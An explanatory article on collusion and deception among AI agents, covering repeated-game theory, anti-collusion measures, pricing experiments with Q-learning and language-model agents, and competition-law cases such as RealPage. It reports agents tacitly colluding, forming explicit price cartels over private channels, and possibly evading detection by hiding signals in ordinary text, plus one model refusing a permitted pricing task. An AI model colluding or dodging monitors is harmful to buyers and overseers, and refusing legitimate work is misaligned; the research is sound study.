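# Collusion and deception among AI agents, and how institutions can check them

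## What collusion and deception among agents are, and what a check does

Collusion and deception are two ways AI agents that act for people can come to act against them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or setting prices. In a language-model agent, a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) chooses the actions. Other agents are simpler programs that learn one job by trial and error. Agents increasingly work together, compete and check one another's output. By 2025, the AI company Anthropic had let Claude set prices in a small real shop, and Delta Airlines had announced that generative AI was setting part of its domestic fares. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites both as early cases of firms handing pricing over to language models.

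People have long relied on courts, regulators and auditors to deal with businesses that rig prices and employees who falsify accounts. It is unclear how much of that experience applies to AI agents, partly because basic terms such as "collusion" and "deception" are harder to define when the parties are programs.

### The terms

An assistant that books restaurant tables is an everyday example of an agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, points out that such an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user cancel all but one later. This would benefit only the user. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and that others can hold responsible for it.

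Collusion is cooperation between agents that breaks the rules they are under or harms those they are meant to serve. For example, two Sydney waste firms, Bingo Industries and Aussie Skips, agreed to charge more for removing building waste, and the Federal Court fined them AU$30 million and AU$3.5 million respectively. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites this case and surveys how people counter collusion and which of their methods might work on AI.

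In tacit collusion, the parties coordinate without an agreement or messages, by watching and responding to each other's moves. For example, two petrol stations at a crossroads can see each other's prices. If each has learned that the other will quickly match a price cut, both may keep their prices high. Prices alone are not enough to tell whether this has happened. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tells consumers that stations that raise prices together may be fixing them, or may be responding independently to the same market conditions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the distinction between tacit and explicit collusion may break down for AI agents, because their communication can take forms very unlike human speech.

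Deception means causing another party, human or AI, to believe something false in order to gain by it. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* (2020), Heather Roff gives the example of a badly specified tax assistant that leaves some income off a return so that its user is less likely to owe money. Omissions and misleading true statements can both be deceptive. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition that covers both and that an observer can apply without access to a system's internal states. Calling a system deceptive does not imply that it is conscious, but it does imply that the system misleads in order to gain something. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes a model that repeats a common misconception because its training made that sentence likely from a system that produces a falsehood because of its effect on the listener.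 Only the second is deception in the sense used here. A single false answer rarely shows which of the two occurred, so an evaluator has to change what the system stands to gain and see whether the answer changes too.

An institution, such as a football league, is a lasting set of rules, with someone or something that applies them and consequences for breaking them. A check is narrower. It is a power that one party holds to observe, block, correct or punish what another does. A referee's power to send a player off is a check, and so is the much weaker power of a "probity adviser", an outsider who attends the meetings where officials award a construction contract, but only to observe.

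### Whose interests, and which rules

People mostly use several agents so that the agents can cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, defines collusion as "undesired cooperation", but doesn't specify who must find the cooperation undesirable. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it is the system's designer, whose rules or objectives the colluding agents get around. Foresight Institute's *Working Group 1*, a workshop discussion, counted cooperation between AI agents as collusion when it harms humans.

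These tests can disagree. Suppose two rival shops buy the same pricing agent and the two copies settle on a high price. If the vendor built the agent to do that, neither copy has broken a designer's rule, and each has served its own operator well. It is still collusion, because the market's rules require competition for the sake of the buyers. Now suppose two small hospitals' purchasing agents pool their orders to get a discount. They too coordinate at someone else's expense (the supplier's), but most people would call it good purchasing. The agents behave in much the same way in both cases, but the rules protect the shops' buyers from this coordination and don't protect the hospitals' supplier.

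The same problem arises inside a single organisation when one agent checks another's work. If a coding agent and a reviewing agent make things easier for each other, they are cooperating, but the operator loses the independent review they wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that many promising approaches to AI safety rely on AI systems not cooperating with each other, including schemes in which some systems help people supervise others.

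*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by giving a group of agents an explicit joint score to maximise. A coalition of two or more agents counts as colluding if its choices lower the score by at least a set margin from what the group achieves under normal operation. In one setting, a simulated classroom, agents divide up chores and two of them share a private channel. In one message, an agent offers to copy the poster and suggests that its partner do something else, to avoid duplicating work. In another run, in which the researchers had prompted the pair to pursue a goal of their own, an agent suggests avoiding the heavy poster work and pranking the teacher instead. Both messages propose private deals about who does what, and the joint score is needed to tell them apart. Messages are also unreliable evidence of collusion because some agents planned in writing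 to collude and then often chose innocent actions. The method depends on the experimenters having defined a joint score, which nobody has done for an actual market.

### When collusion can last

Each colluding firm could make more, for a while, by cheating the other. The theory of repeated games, the mathematics of parties who interact many times, gives the condition under which the firms keep to their deal anyway.

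Let C be a firm's profit in each period of collusion. Let D be its profit in the one period in which it undercuts its partner, and N its profit in each period after collusion has collapsed into ordinary competition, where D > C > N. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight the firm puts on profit in the next period relative to profit now. At an interest rate R, d is 1/(1 + R), so it is close to 1 when interest is low or periods are short. Doubt about whether there will be a next period lowers d.

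Suppose both firms follow a crude rule: collude until somebody cheats, then compete for ever. A firm that keeps to the deal earns C + dC + d²C and so on, which sums to C/(1 − d). A firm that cheats earns D once and N from then on, which is worth D + dN/(1 − d). Keeping to the deal is at least as good when

C/(1 − d) ≥ D + dN/(1 − d).

Multiplying through by (1 − d) gives C ≥ (1 − d)D + dN. Collecting the terms in d gives d(D − N) ≥ D − C, and so

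d ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from cheating. The bottom is that gain plus C − N, the amount the cheat then loses in each later period. Keppo and colleagues state the condition in this general form. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) work out the case of firms that sell the same product at the same cost in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. In that case, N is zero because competition drives the price down to cost, and a firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole market for one period. If the total collusive profit is 100, two firms get 50 each and need a d of at least 0.5, while four firms get 25 each and need at least 0.75.

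With an authority in place, each firm faces a 10% chance of a fine of 200 in each period of collusion. The expected cost is 20, so C falls from 50 to 30, assuming the firms go back to colluding after a fine. If a firm that cheats on its partner escapes the fine, D stays at 100 and the threshold is 70/100, or 0.7.

| Case | C | D | N | Lowest d at which collusion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, no fine | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |
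| Four firms, no fine | 25 | 100 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Two firms, 10% chance of a fine of 200, cheat also at risk | 30 | 80 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Two firms, same fine, cheat escapes it | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Two firms, chance of the fine raised to 20%, cheat escapes it | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.9 |

The condition identifies where collusion is possible, but it does not predict that collusion will happen. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory is little help in determining whether a particular industry will settle on a collusive price, or on which one. The condition can also apply where there are no prices. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) applies the same reasoning to researchers who volunteer to review each other's papers and file dishonest reports in each other's favour, an arrangement that a single honest report ends permanently.

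Collusion does not require a human mind. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, pairs of language-model agents told to value future profit settled on prices about 22% above the competitive price, which is the price expected when firms compete without colluding. Pairs told to care only about present profit charged the competitive price.

### Five families of measures

Idowu and colleagues sort human defences against collusion into five families: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. They describe the families in words, but each family affects a term in the condition above, though not always the same one.

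Sanctions lower C. In the table, a fine on everyone, including cheats, raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.625. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest penalties in the reward from which an agent learns, the loss of tools or communication channels, and exclusion from the platform. Exclusion works through d, because it shortens the future in which colluders expect to profit. A 10% chance per period of permanent exclusion would raise the two-firm threshold from 0.5 to about 0.56. Idowu and colleagues also report a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which learned collusion fell towards zero as the penalty for pricing above the market average grew. That result is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the penalty into the learning rule, which a regulator can't do with someone else's agent.

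A leniency programme spares or rewards the first colluder who confesses and gives evidence, which mainly raises D. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel. In the table, the rise from 0.625 to 0.7 comes from immunity alone, with the fine unchanged, and a reward would increase it further. Leniency can also raise N by protecting the defector afterwards. Under a scheme Banerjee proposed in 2023, the first pricing agent to cut its price gets a guaranteed top-up if the others try to punish it. If the top-up raised N to 20 in the case without a fine, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.625. In theory no agent ever collects the top-up, because the guarantee is enough to make them all rush to defect first.

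Outside monitoring and auditing lower C further by making the fine more likely. Doubling the chance of detection from 10% to 20% raises the patience threshold from 0.7 to 0.9. At 25%, the expected fine cancels the whole collusive profit, so no degree of patience is enough to sustain collusion. AI agents seem well suited to monitoring because their messages, tool calls and prices can all be logged. Idowu and colleagues propose adding overseer agents with no stake in the outcome, and some random audits, so that agents cannot learn to behave only when they expect scrutiny.

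Colluders also have to monitor each other. Keppo and colleagues calculate that if a firm's cheating is detected with probability q, the threshold becomes (D − C)/(D − C + q(C − N)). For two firms sharing 100, it is 0.5 when cheating is always detected, 0.67 when it is detected half the time and 0.83 when it is detected one time in five. Market design can make monitoring harder. Sealed-bid auctions do this by letting a cartel member undercut the others and win before they find out. The European Commission had a similar aim when it made container shipping lines stop announcing price rises that they had not committed to.

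Other designs change different terms. Adding sellers reduces C for each one. Possible entry by a new firm makes future profits from collusion less worth protecting. In the model of Ivaldi and colleagues, a 50% chance of entry in any later period raises the two-firm threshold to 0.67. Making the firms compete less often effectively lowers d, because retaliation comes later. If they compete only every fourth period, the threshold rises to 0.84. The US government did this by buying vaccines in bulk, through larger and less frequent contracts, so that each contract offered more to a firm that stopped colluding.

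Governance covers the procedures around all this and changes no payoff directly. Bidders sign certificates that they have not consulted their rivals, which makes later prosecution easier and so raises the chance of a fine. Agencies rotate their staff so that inspectors do not come to adopt the industry's view, which keeps that chance from falling. Idowu and colleagues list AI versions of these procedures, including denying the team that tunes an agent access to the detection thresholds, which also keeps the chance from falling. Rotating model versions and interaction partners, or giving people the power to suspend agents, lowers d, because an agent has less reason to show restraint today toward a partner that may be gone tomorrow.

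The families of measures can also interfere with each other. Hiding prices from sellers weakens a cartel, but if the prices are also hidden from the regulator, it has less evidence against the cartel. Restricting communication between agents may also prevent them from reporting misconduct. Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly consider the measures one at a time, and that their analysis is conceptual and doesn't test the full range experimentally.

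### Four difficulties in moving them to AI

Blame is harder to assign when AI agents collude than when people do. Investigators of a human cartel can trace a decision to a person in a meeting. When two agents drift into charging high prices, Idowu and colleagues observe, it is extraordinarily hard to say which part of the training produced the result, and responsibility could lie with the developer of the underlying model, the firm that adapted it, the operator or the platform. Fining the operator is the obvious remedy and gives operators a reason to look for collusion, but it also punishes some of them for behaviour they neither programmed nor foresaw.

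An agent can also be copied, altered or restarted at almost no cost. A developer whose "Model A" is under sanction could release a "Model A.1" with 1% of its parameters shifted and start with a clean record. Exclusion and reputation both act through the future, and neither has much force on an agent that can shed its past. (The same trick ought to hurt cartels, whose members also need to know whom to punish. But an operator that keeps the same shopfront is easy for its rivals to recognise, whatever model runs behind it.)

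Collusion is hard to tell from good cooperation even when the interests involved are written down. Agents built on the same model or trained on the same data may behave alike without coordinating, and in a new kind of market nobody may know what honest competition would look like. A detector will then penalize useful teamwork if it is too strict and miss the harm if it is too loose.

Finally, agents adapt to detection. If certain patterns bring penalties, learning agents may add noise to their prices, take turns winning, or hide signals in ordinary-looking text. They might even exploit leniency programs by alternately colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Idowu and colleagues write that regulation changes over years or decades, while agents can change strategy in hours or minutes.

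Measures against human collusion and deception developed over centuries, mostly in response to cartels that had already done harm. One view is that courts, regulators and auditors can be extended to AI agents in the same way, one failure at a time. The other view is that agents will spread and adapt too fast for that, so someone has to design the rules and assign the power to enforce them before they are needed.

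## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Hotels and airlines have used software to set prices for decades, mostly with programs that follow rules a person wrote, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival. The worry about collusion grew when programs began to learn their own rules by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put such programs into a simulated market, where the programs regularly settled on prices well above the competitive level. Nobody had told them to collude, and they could not send each other messages.

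### How the programs learn

The programs used Q-learning, a method that dates from 1989. A Q-learning program keeps a table in which each row is a situation, each column is a price the program can charge, and each cell is an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. In this experiment, a situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table had 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 cells.

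In each period, the program finds the row for the current situation and usually charges the price with the highest value in it. It then observes its profit and the rival's new price, and corrects the one cell it used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × highest value in the next row)

Here α is the learning rate (0.15 in the main experiment) and δ is the weight on future profit (0.95), written as d in the repeated-game condition. Suppose the cell holds 5, the profit is 0.3 and the highest value in the next row is 6. The new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6), or 5.15. The method is slow because each update changes only one of the 3,375 cells.

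The program sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always charged the price that looked best, it would never learn much about the others. The chance of a random pick starts at 100% and shrinks over time. In the main experiment it was about 67% after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

The market had two firms, each of which could make a unit for 1. Their products were similar but not identical, so a cheaper seller gained customers without taking all of them. If the firms charged p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who bought from the first was

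e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1),

where the final 1 stands for people who bought from neither. In this market the competitive price is about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Each firm earns about 0.22 per period at the first price and 0.34 at the second.

Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by how far profits had moved from one level to the other:

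profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means the firms earn as much as a monopolist would. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session once neither program's preferred price had changed in any row for 100,000 periods. In the main experiment the average gain was 85%, or about 44% more profit per firm than under competition. The gain ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and how quickly random choices faded.

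The result also held up fairly well when the researchers changed the market, though they made the changes one at a time.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms (main experiment) | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand varies strongly at random | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

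The drop with three and four firms is partly a learning problem, because the table grows to about 50,000 cells with three firms and more than 750,000 with four. When the programs explored more to compensate, three firms reached about 75%. A review of older laboratory experiments with people found that tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four. In some later experiments, however, people did about as well as these programs.

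### What happens after a price cut

Economists call high prices collusion only if something also makes undercutting unprofitable. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to charge less for a single period. After that, both programs followed their tables again.

In the sessions where both programs had settled on a price of 1.78, the other program lowered its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, in the period after the forced cut, whether that cut had been large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The brief price war cost the program that had made the cut about 3 to 4% of its discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

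Economists call the first part of this pattern punishment, and the climb back is a kind of forgiveness. Forgiveness was probably necessary because the programs made random price cuts throughout their learning. If they had responded to a single cut by competing forever, the first random cut would have ended collusion. The researchers never saw the programs learn that response.

Small cuts produced the most telling response. When the researchers lowered one program's price only from 1.78 to 1.74, both programs dropped to about 1.55 in the next period. A system that was just drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away from it. The program whose price had been cut also lowered it again before observing any reaction from its rival, so its table already reflected the coming price war.

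### Strategy or poor exploration

Prices can also stay high because the programs learn poorly. Suppose a program tries undercutting early on, while its rival is still choosing at random, and happens to earn little. It then assigns that price a low value. As it makes fewer random choices, it tries the price less often, and may never learn that undercutting has become profitable. If this happens to both programs, prices stay high even though neither would respond if the other cut its price.

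Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. They study a market for a storable good, with an application to batteries. They describe programs that receive only past market prices and their own payoffs, and that quickly reach decisions that look collusive.

Buyers pay the high price either way, but the explanation affects how long it is likely to last and what could bring it down. If the programs have failed to find a profitable price cut, a competitor with better software can find it. A regulator might also change how the programs learn. Abada and Lambin show that in the market they studied, a regulator can get a socially desirable outcome by requiring the programs to learn in a decentralised way, or by intervening at a suitable point while they learn. But if each program has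 learned to respond to rivals' price cuts, better software may just learn to keep its price high too.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated the objection because of a 2008 simulation by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs with no memory of past moves held back output even more than programs with memory. Programs without memory can't respond to a rival's price cut, so their high prices looked like a mistake. When Calvano and colleagues removed their own programs' memory, the profit gain almost disappeared. They also made the programs less patient by lowering δ. Collusion under the compete-for-ever rule needs a δ of about 0.4 in this market, and at 0.35 the gain had fallen to 16%. Up to 12 percentage points of that could be rounding, because the 15 prices available to the programs did not include the exact competitive price.

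Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best possible reply to each program's final strategy. In about half of the sessions of the main experiment, both programs were already playing their best reply, and on average they missed only 0.2% of the profit available. Within limits, more exploration went with higher profits, the opposite of what we would expect if poor exploration explained the high prices. These tests make bad learning an unlikely explanation for the high prices in their market. They are weaker evidence about Abada and Lambin's market, where the programs can't directly observe what a rival did.

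Slow learning is a more serious weakness. At mid-range settings the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or around eight years at one price every five minutes. In *Artificial Collusion*, first circulated in 2022, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel find that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to the firm. They also object that the simulations commit competitors to using the same algorithm.

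Two partial answers are that profits in Calvano and colleagues' simulations began to rise long before the programs had settled, and that a firm could train its program in advance. But when the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, to a somewhat lower level. The programs had learned mostly how to collude with one particular rival, and a real firm can't practise against its competitor's software in private.

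### Language models and the wording of a prompt

A language model doesn't need this long practice, because it can use what it learned in training to set a plausible price in the first period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received its costs, a price above which nobody would buy, and the notes it had written to itself in the period before. It also received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. It did not know how demand worked or that its rival was a program.

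Every agent had instructions to maximise its user's long-run profit, but the prompts differed in a few lines. A cautious version added that the agent should explore many strategies but "should not take actions which undermine profitability". A bolder version also encouraged exploration, including risky or aggressive options, and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither wording is about collusion, and a shopkeeper could easily have written either.

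Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. With the bolder prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, and the firms captured about 55% of the possible gain from collusion. With the cautious prompt, prices were substantially higher, in some runs even above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The extra information in the bolder prompt doesn't seem to explain the difference. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether a lower price usually sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20.

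The agents' notes offer some evidence about the cause. Agents with the cautious prompt wrote more about holding prices steady and avoiding price wars, and agents with the bolder prompt wrote more about undercutting. A language model's stated reasons may have little to do with its behaviour, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affected prices. They went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set its price again. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much.

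The notes influence prices modestly, and only 239 of their 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. The evidence that the agents retaliate is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated retaliation with a regression instead of forcing one agent to cut its price. With the cautious prompt, a 10-cent cut by one agent was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period. With the bolder prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. Calvano and colleagues' programs, by contrast, cut prices by 13% in response to almost any price cut. The language models may be keeping prices high mainly because they expect a cut to set off a price war, even though they would barely retaliate themselves.

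Poor learning is a possible explanation here too, but GPT-4 could at least find a profitable price when it had no competitor. Within 100 periods it was capturing 99% of the best possible profit almost all the time. (Claude 2.1, which the researchers also tried, refused to continue in two of three runs because it might be helping to manipulate prices, although it was the only seller in the market.)

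Telling agents to care less about the future does not always bring prices down. When Fish and colleagues rewrote the bolder prompt to say that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents became more likely to mention price wars in their notes. Keppo and colleagues had obtained competitive prices with a much stronger instruction, telling agents to care only about present profit. The two results are compatible because an agent with a mild preference for early profit is still patient enough to collude in theory.

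Fish and colleagues repeated the test with the cautious prompt on the newer GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, and the firms captured about 43% of the possible gain. That is less than with GPT-4 and the same prompt, but still far from competitive. A follow-up study found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

Prompt wording also mattered in auctions. In one simulation, two bidders valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

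### More sellers, different models and a private channel

Collusion should be harder when a market has more sellers and they use different software. Fish and colleagues tested a small difference between sellers by giving one firm the cautious prompt and the other the bolder one. Both still priced above the competitive level, and the bolder agent earned more.

According to Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), Keppo and colleagues found that collusion survived when the language models differed in size, but not when a language model faced a Q-learning program. They also found that adding sellers reduced collusion, though not steadily. Cahyono also cites evidence that models from the same family coordinate more successfully, and that a single seller can break up algorithmic collusion by following a "no-regret" strategy, one that over time does at least as well as the best fixed choice. A variety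 of software therefore gives a market some protection, but there may not be much variety if firms buy from the same few AI companies.

The agents discussed so far see only prices. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied language models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers, as on a stock exchange. They let sellers chat and put pressure on the sellers' margins. Ghaemi reports in the survey *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* that agents with a chat channel quickly formed explicit cartels. Cahyono notes that monitoring combined with message restrictions reduced the coordination.

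Anthropic's August 2026 post *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes a pricing game that tests both conditions. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price of 10 and resold them, each aiming to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

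When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't establish that. Sellers with identical costs also reach the same price when they compete hard, which here would be just above 10. The post omits the matched price, the number of runs and the models used. The agreement on price floors is much clearer evidence of collusion, and it suggests that adding more sellers may not help much if they can talk to each other.

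Another explanation Anthropic offers for the matching is that agents built on the same model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work the same name. If the same happens with prices, agents could arrive at one high price without any threat or agreement, and a test that looks for retaliation would miss it.

Newer models may not price competitively even at the start. In October 2026, Cahyono ran a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, using Fish and colleagues' prompts, to test whether collusion would persist after its cause was removed. The test failed because fresh agents did not price competitively, so there was no competitive behaviour to return to.

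### Evidence from real markets

Automated pricing is common. Calvano and colleagues cite a study which found that, in 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of about 1,600 best-selling Amazon items used it. Fish and colleagues report that AI's share of pricing jobs has risen more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Besides Delta, they list Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, as recent adopters of generative AI for pricing.

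Faster-growing markups could result from collusion or from software that better predicts what each customer will pay. Comparing petrol stations that have a nearby rival with those that don't is one way to separate the two explanations. If the software only predicts better, margins should rise at both kinds of station. If it weakens competition, they should rise mainly at stations with a rival, and most where the rival uses it too. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu examined algorithmic pricing in the German retail petrol market in a 2024 paper, which Fish and colleagues count among the empirical evidence supporting the concern about pricing algorithms.

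The evidence covered here on collusion between language models comes from simulations, which leave out much of what real sellers deal with, such as cost changes that rivals can't see. If a competitor cuts its price because its supplier became cheaper, an agent that mistakes the cut for deliberate undercutting will start a pointless price war, but an agent that ignores price cuts encourages rivals to undercut it. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how well collusion would hold up under such shocks. Outsiders also rarely know which software a firm uses, let alone how often a manager overrides it or what its prompt says, and in the simulations a few words in the prompt were enough to change prices substantially.

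Calvano and colleagues suggest that an authority could obtain a suspect program and run it in a replica of its market, something no one can do with a human manager. To test a language-model agent, the authority would also need the exact language model and prompt, and a good enough model of the industry to know what competition would look like there.

The firms may be no better informed. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not. Several merchants could each get that answer, use the model in good faith, and still charge too much. The researchers could calculate that the competitive price in their simulation was 1.47, but a merchant who sees healthy profits and rivals charging similar prices has no such benchmark.

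## Competition law applied to pricing software

A merchant whose pricing agent has learned to keep prices high has usually broken no law. US and EU law prohibit rivals from fixing prices together, but neither treats a high price as price-fixing if each firm arrived at it alone. Using the programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulated market would probably be lawful, even though they captured most of a monopolist's extra profit. Pricing software gets firms into legal trouble mainly when people use it to carry out a price-fixing deal, or when it uses rivals' confidential data.

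### Why the law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Rivals don't violate it merely by charging the same price or raising prices on the same day. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains that a plaintiff has to show either an agreement or "plus factors", meaning further evidence that the firms coordinated instead of deciding independently. A meeting between the firms shortly before they all raised prices could be such evidence.

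Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers both agreements and "concerted practices". Since the 1970s, the EU's Court of Justice has used the second term for cases where firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without going as far as an agreement. It can be enough that one firm tells another what it plans to charge next month and the other takes this into account. Both EU and UK law require some form of contact between the firms, and leave each firm free to adapt to what it sees its rivals do.

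The petrol stations at a crossroads show why the law does not prohibit tacit collusion. Each owner can read the other's price from the road. To prohibit tacit collusion, a court would have to order the owners to ignore what they can see, which no sensible owner could do, or tell them what to charge, which would make the court a price regulator. The owners would also struggle to know in advance whether they were breaking the law.

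This compromise harms buyers, who pay the same high price whether or not sellers agreed on it. The harm was easier to accept while tacit collusion seemed rare outside markets with two or three sellers, but software may make it more common. *When Codes Collude* (Competition Law Association, 2026) summarises a June 2026 panel at which the economist Gytautas Karklius cited a study of German petrol stations. In that study, algorithmic pricing raised margins by 9% to 28%, depending on the market structure.

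### Deals, shared vendors and independent programs

Competition law is easiest to apply when people make the agreement and software only carries it out. In 2016, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two online sellers of posters had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon. Each had set its repricing software to undercut every rival except the other. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* quotes an email that an employee sent when this arrangement went wrong: "Presume your software is broken, so had to remove you from ignore list."

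A shared vendor is harder to judge, because competitors can coordinate through it without speaking to each other. Lawyers call this "hub and spoke", with the vendor as the hub. Eturas, a booking platform shared by travel agencies in Lithuania, automatically capped the discounts they could offer. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the agencies could be liable for a concerted practice if they knew about the cap and accepted it. Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* notes that liability didn't require a formal agreement among the agencies.

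Competition law is hardest to apply to separate pricing programs that learn to collude unprompted. Nobody made a deal, no vendor passed information between the firms, and each program only reacted to public prices. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) says that the UK ban applies to predictable pricing algorithms only to the extent that the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. It recognises that advanced systems told to maximise profit may learn to coordinate without any human intending to collude.

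Competition authorities hold companies responsible for their automated systems, including those that set prices. Eve Meurgey, a CMA official on the June panel, said that firms may be breaking the law whether they intend to or not. Under UK consumer law, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law*, a business answers for its AI agent as it would for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. But the agent's conduct still has to be illegal for the firm to be liable. An employee who watches a rival's prices and decides not to undercut them hasn't broken competition law, and neither has the employer.

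### The case against RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and the attorneys general of eight states sued it in August 2024. According to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, they alleged that landlords shared confidential data with RealPage, which its software used to set rents, and that the software had features that limited rent cuts and aligned competitors' prices. They also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where rival property managers exchanged sensitive information.

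Confidential data matters in this market because advertised rents can differ from what tenants pay. A landlord may advertise a flat at $2,000 and then offer a free month to whoever signs. If a competitor with ten empty flats can't see what nearby tenants pay, it may lower its own rent to be safe. It has less reason to do so if its software can draw on nearby landlords' signed leases, and those show that tenants are still paying $2,000.

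Pooled data can also make an existing understanding among landlords more stable. Secret discounts are a classic way to cheat on a cartel, and a pool of signed leases makes them easier to detect. That would help landlords sustain collusion if they or the software respond to the discounts.

On November 24, 2025, the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, but RealPage may still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*. A model can still learn from old leases how rents vary with the season or the size of a flat, but they are little use for tracking what a nearby landlord charges today. RealPage also may not give its subscribers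 rental data for any area smaller than a state.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, RealPage must stop discussing pricing strategies, or market trends based on confidential data, at meetings about its pricing software. It must also accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government's lawsuit against property managers that used the software.

The settlement included no fine and no finding of wrongdoing, and it needed court approval. One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". That seems too strong, since the terms remove the data pool that made the case unusual. But they still let RealPage recommend rents based on public listings, so they wouldn't prevent the kind of collusion that Calvano and colleagues observed, in which programs needed only to see each other's prices.

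### The case against the Las Vegas hotels

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued Caesars, Wynn, Treasure Island and other hotel companies on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same price-recommendation software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the guests' claim. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing* calls the ruling the first federal appellate opinion on algorithmic pricing and competition law.

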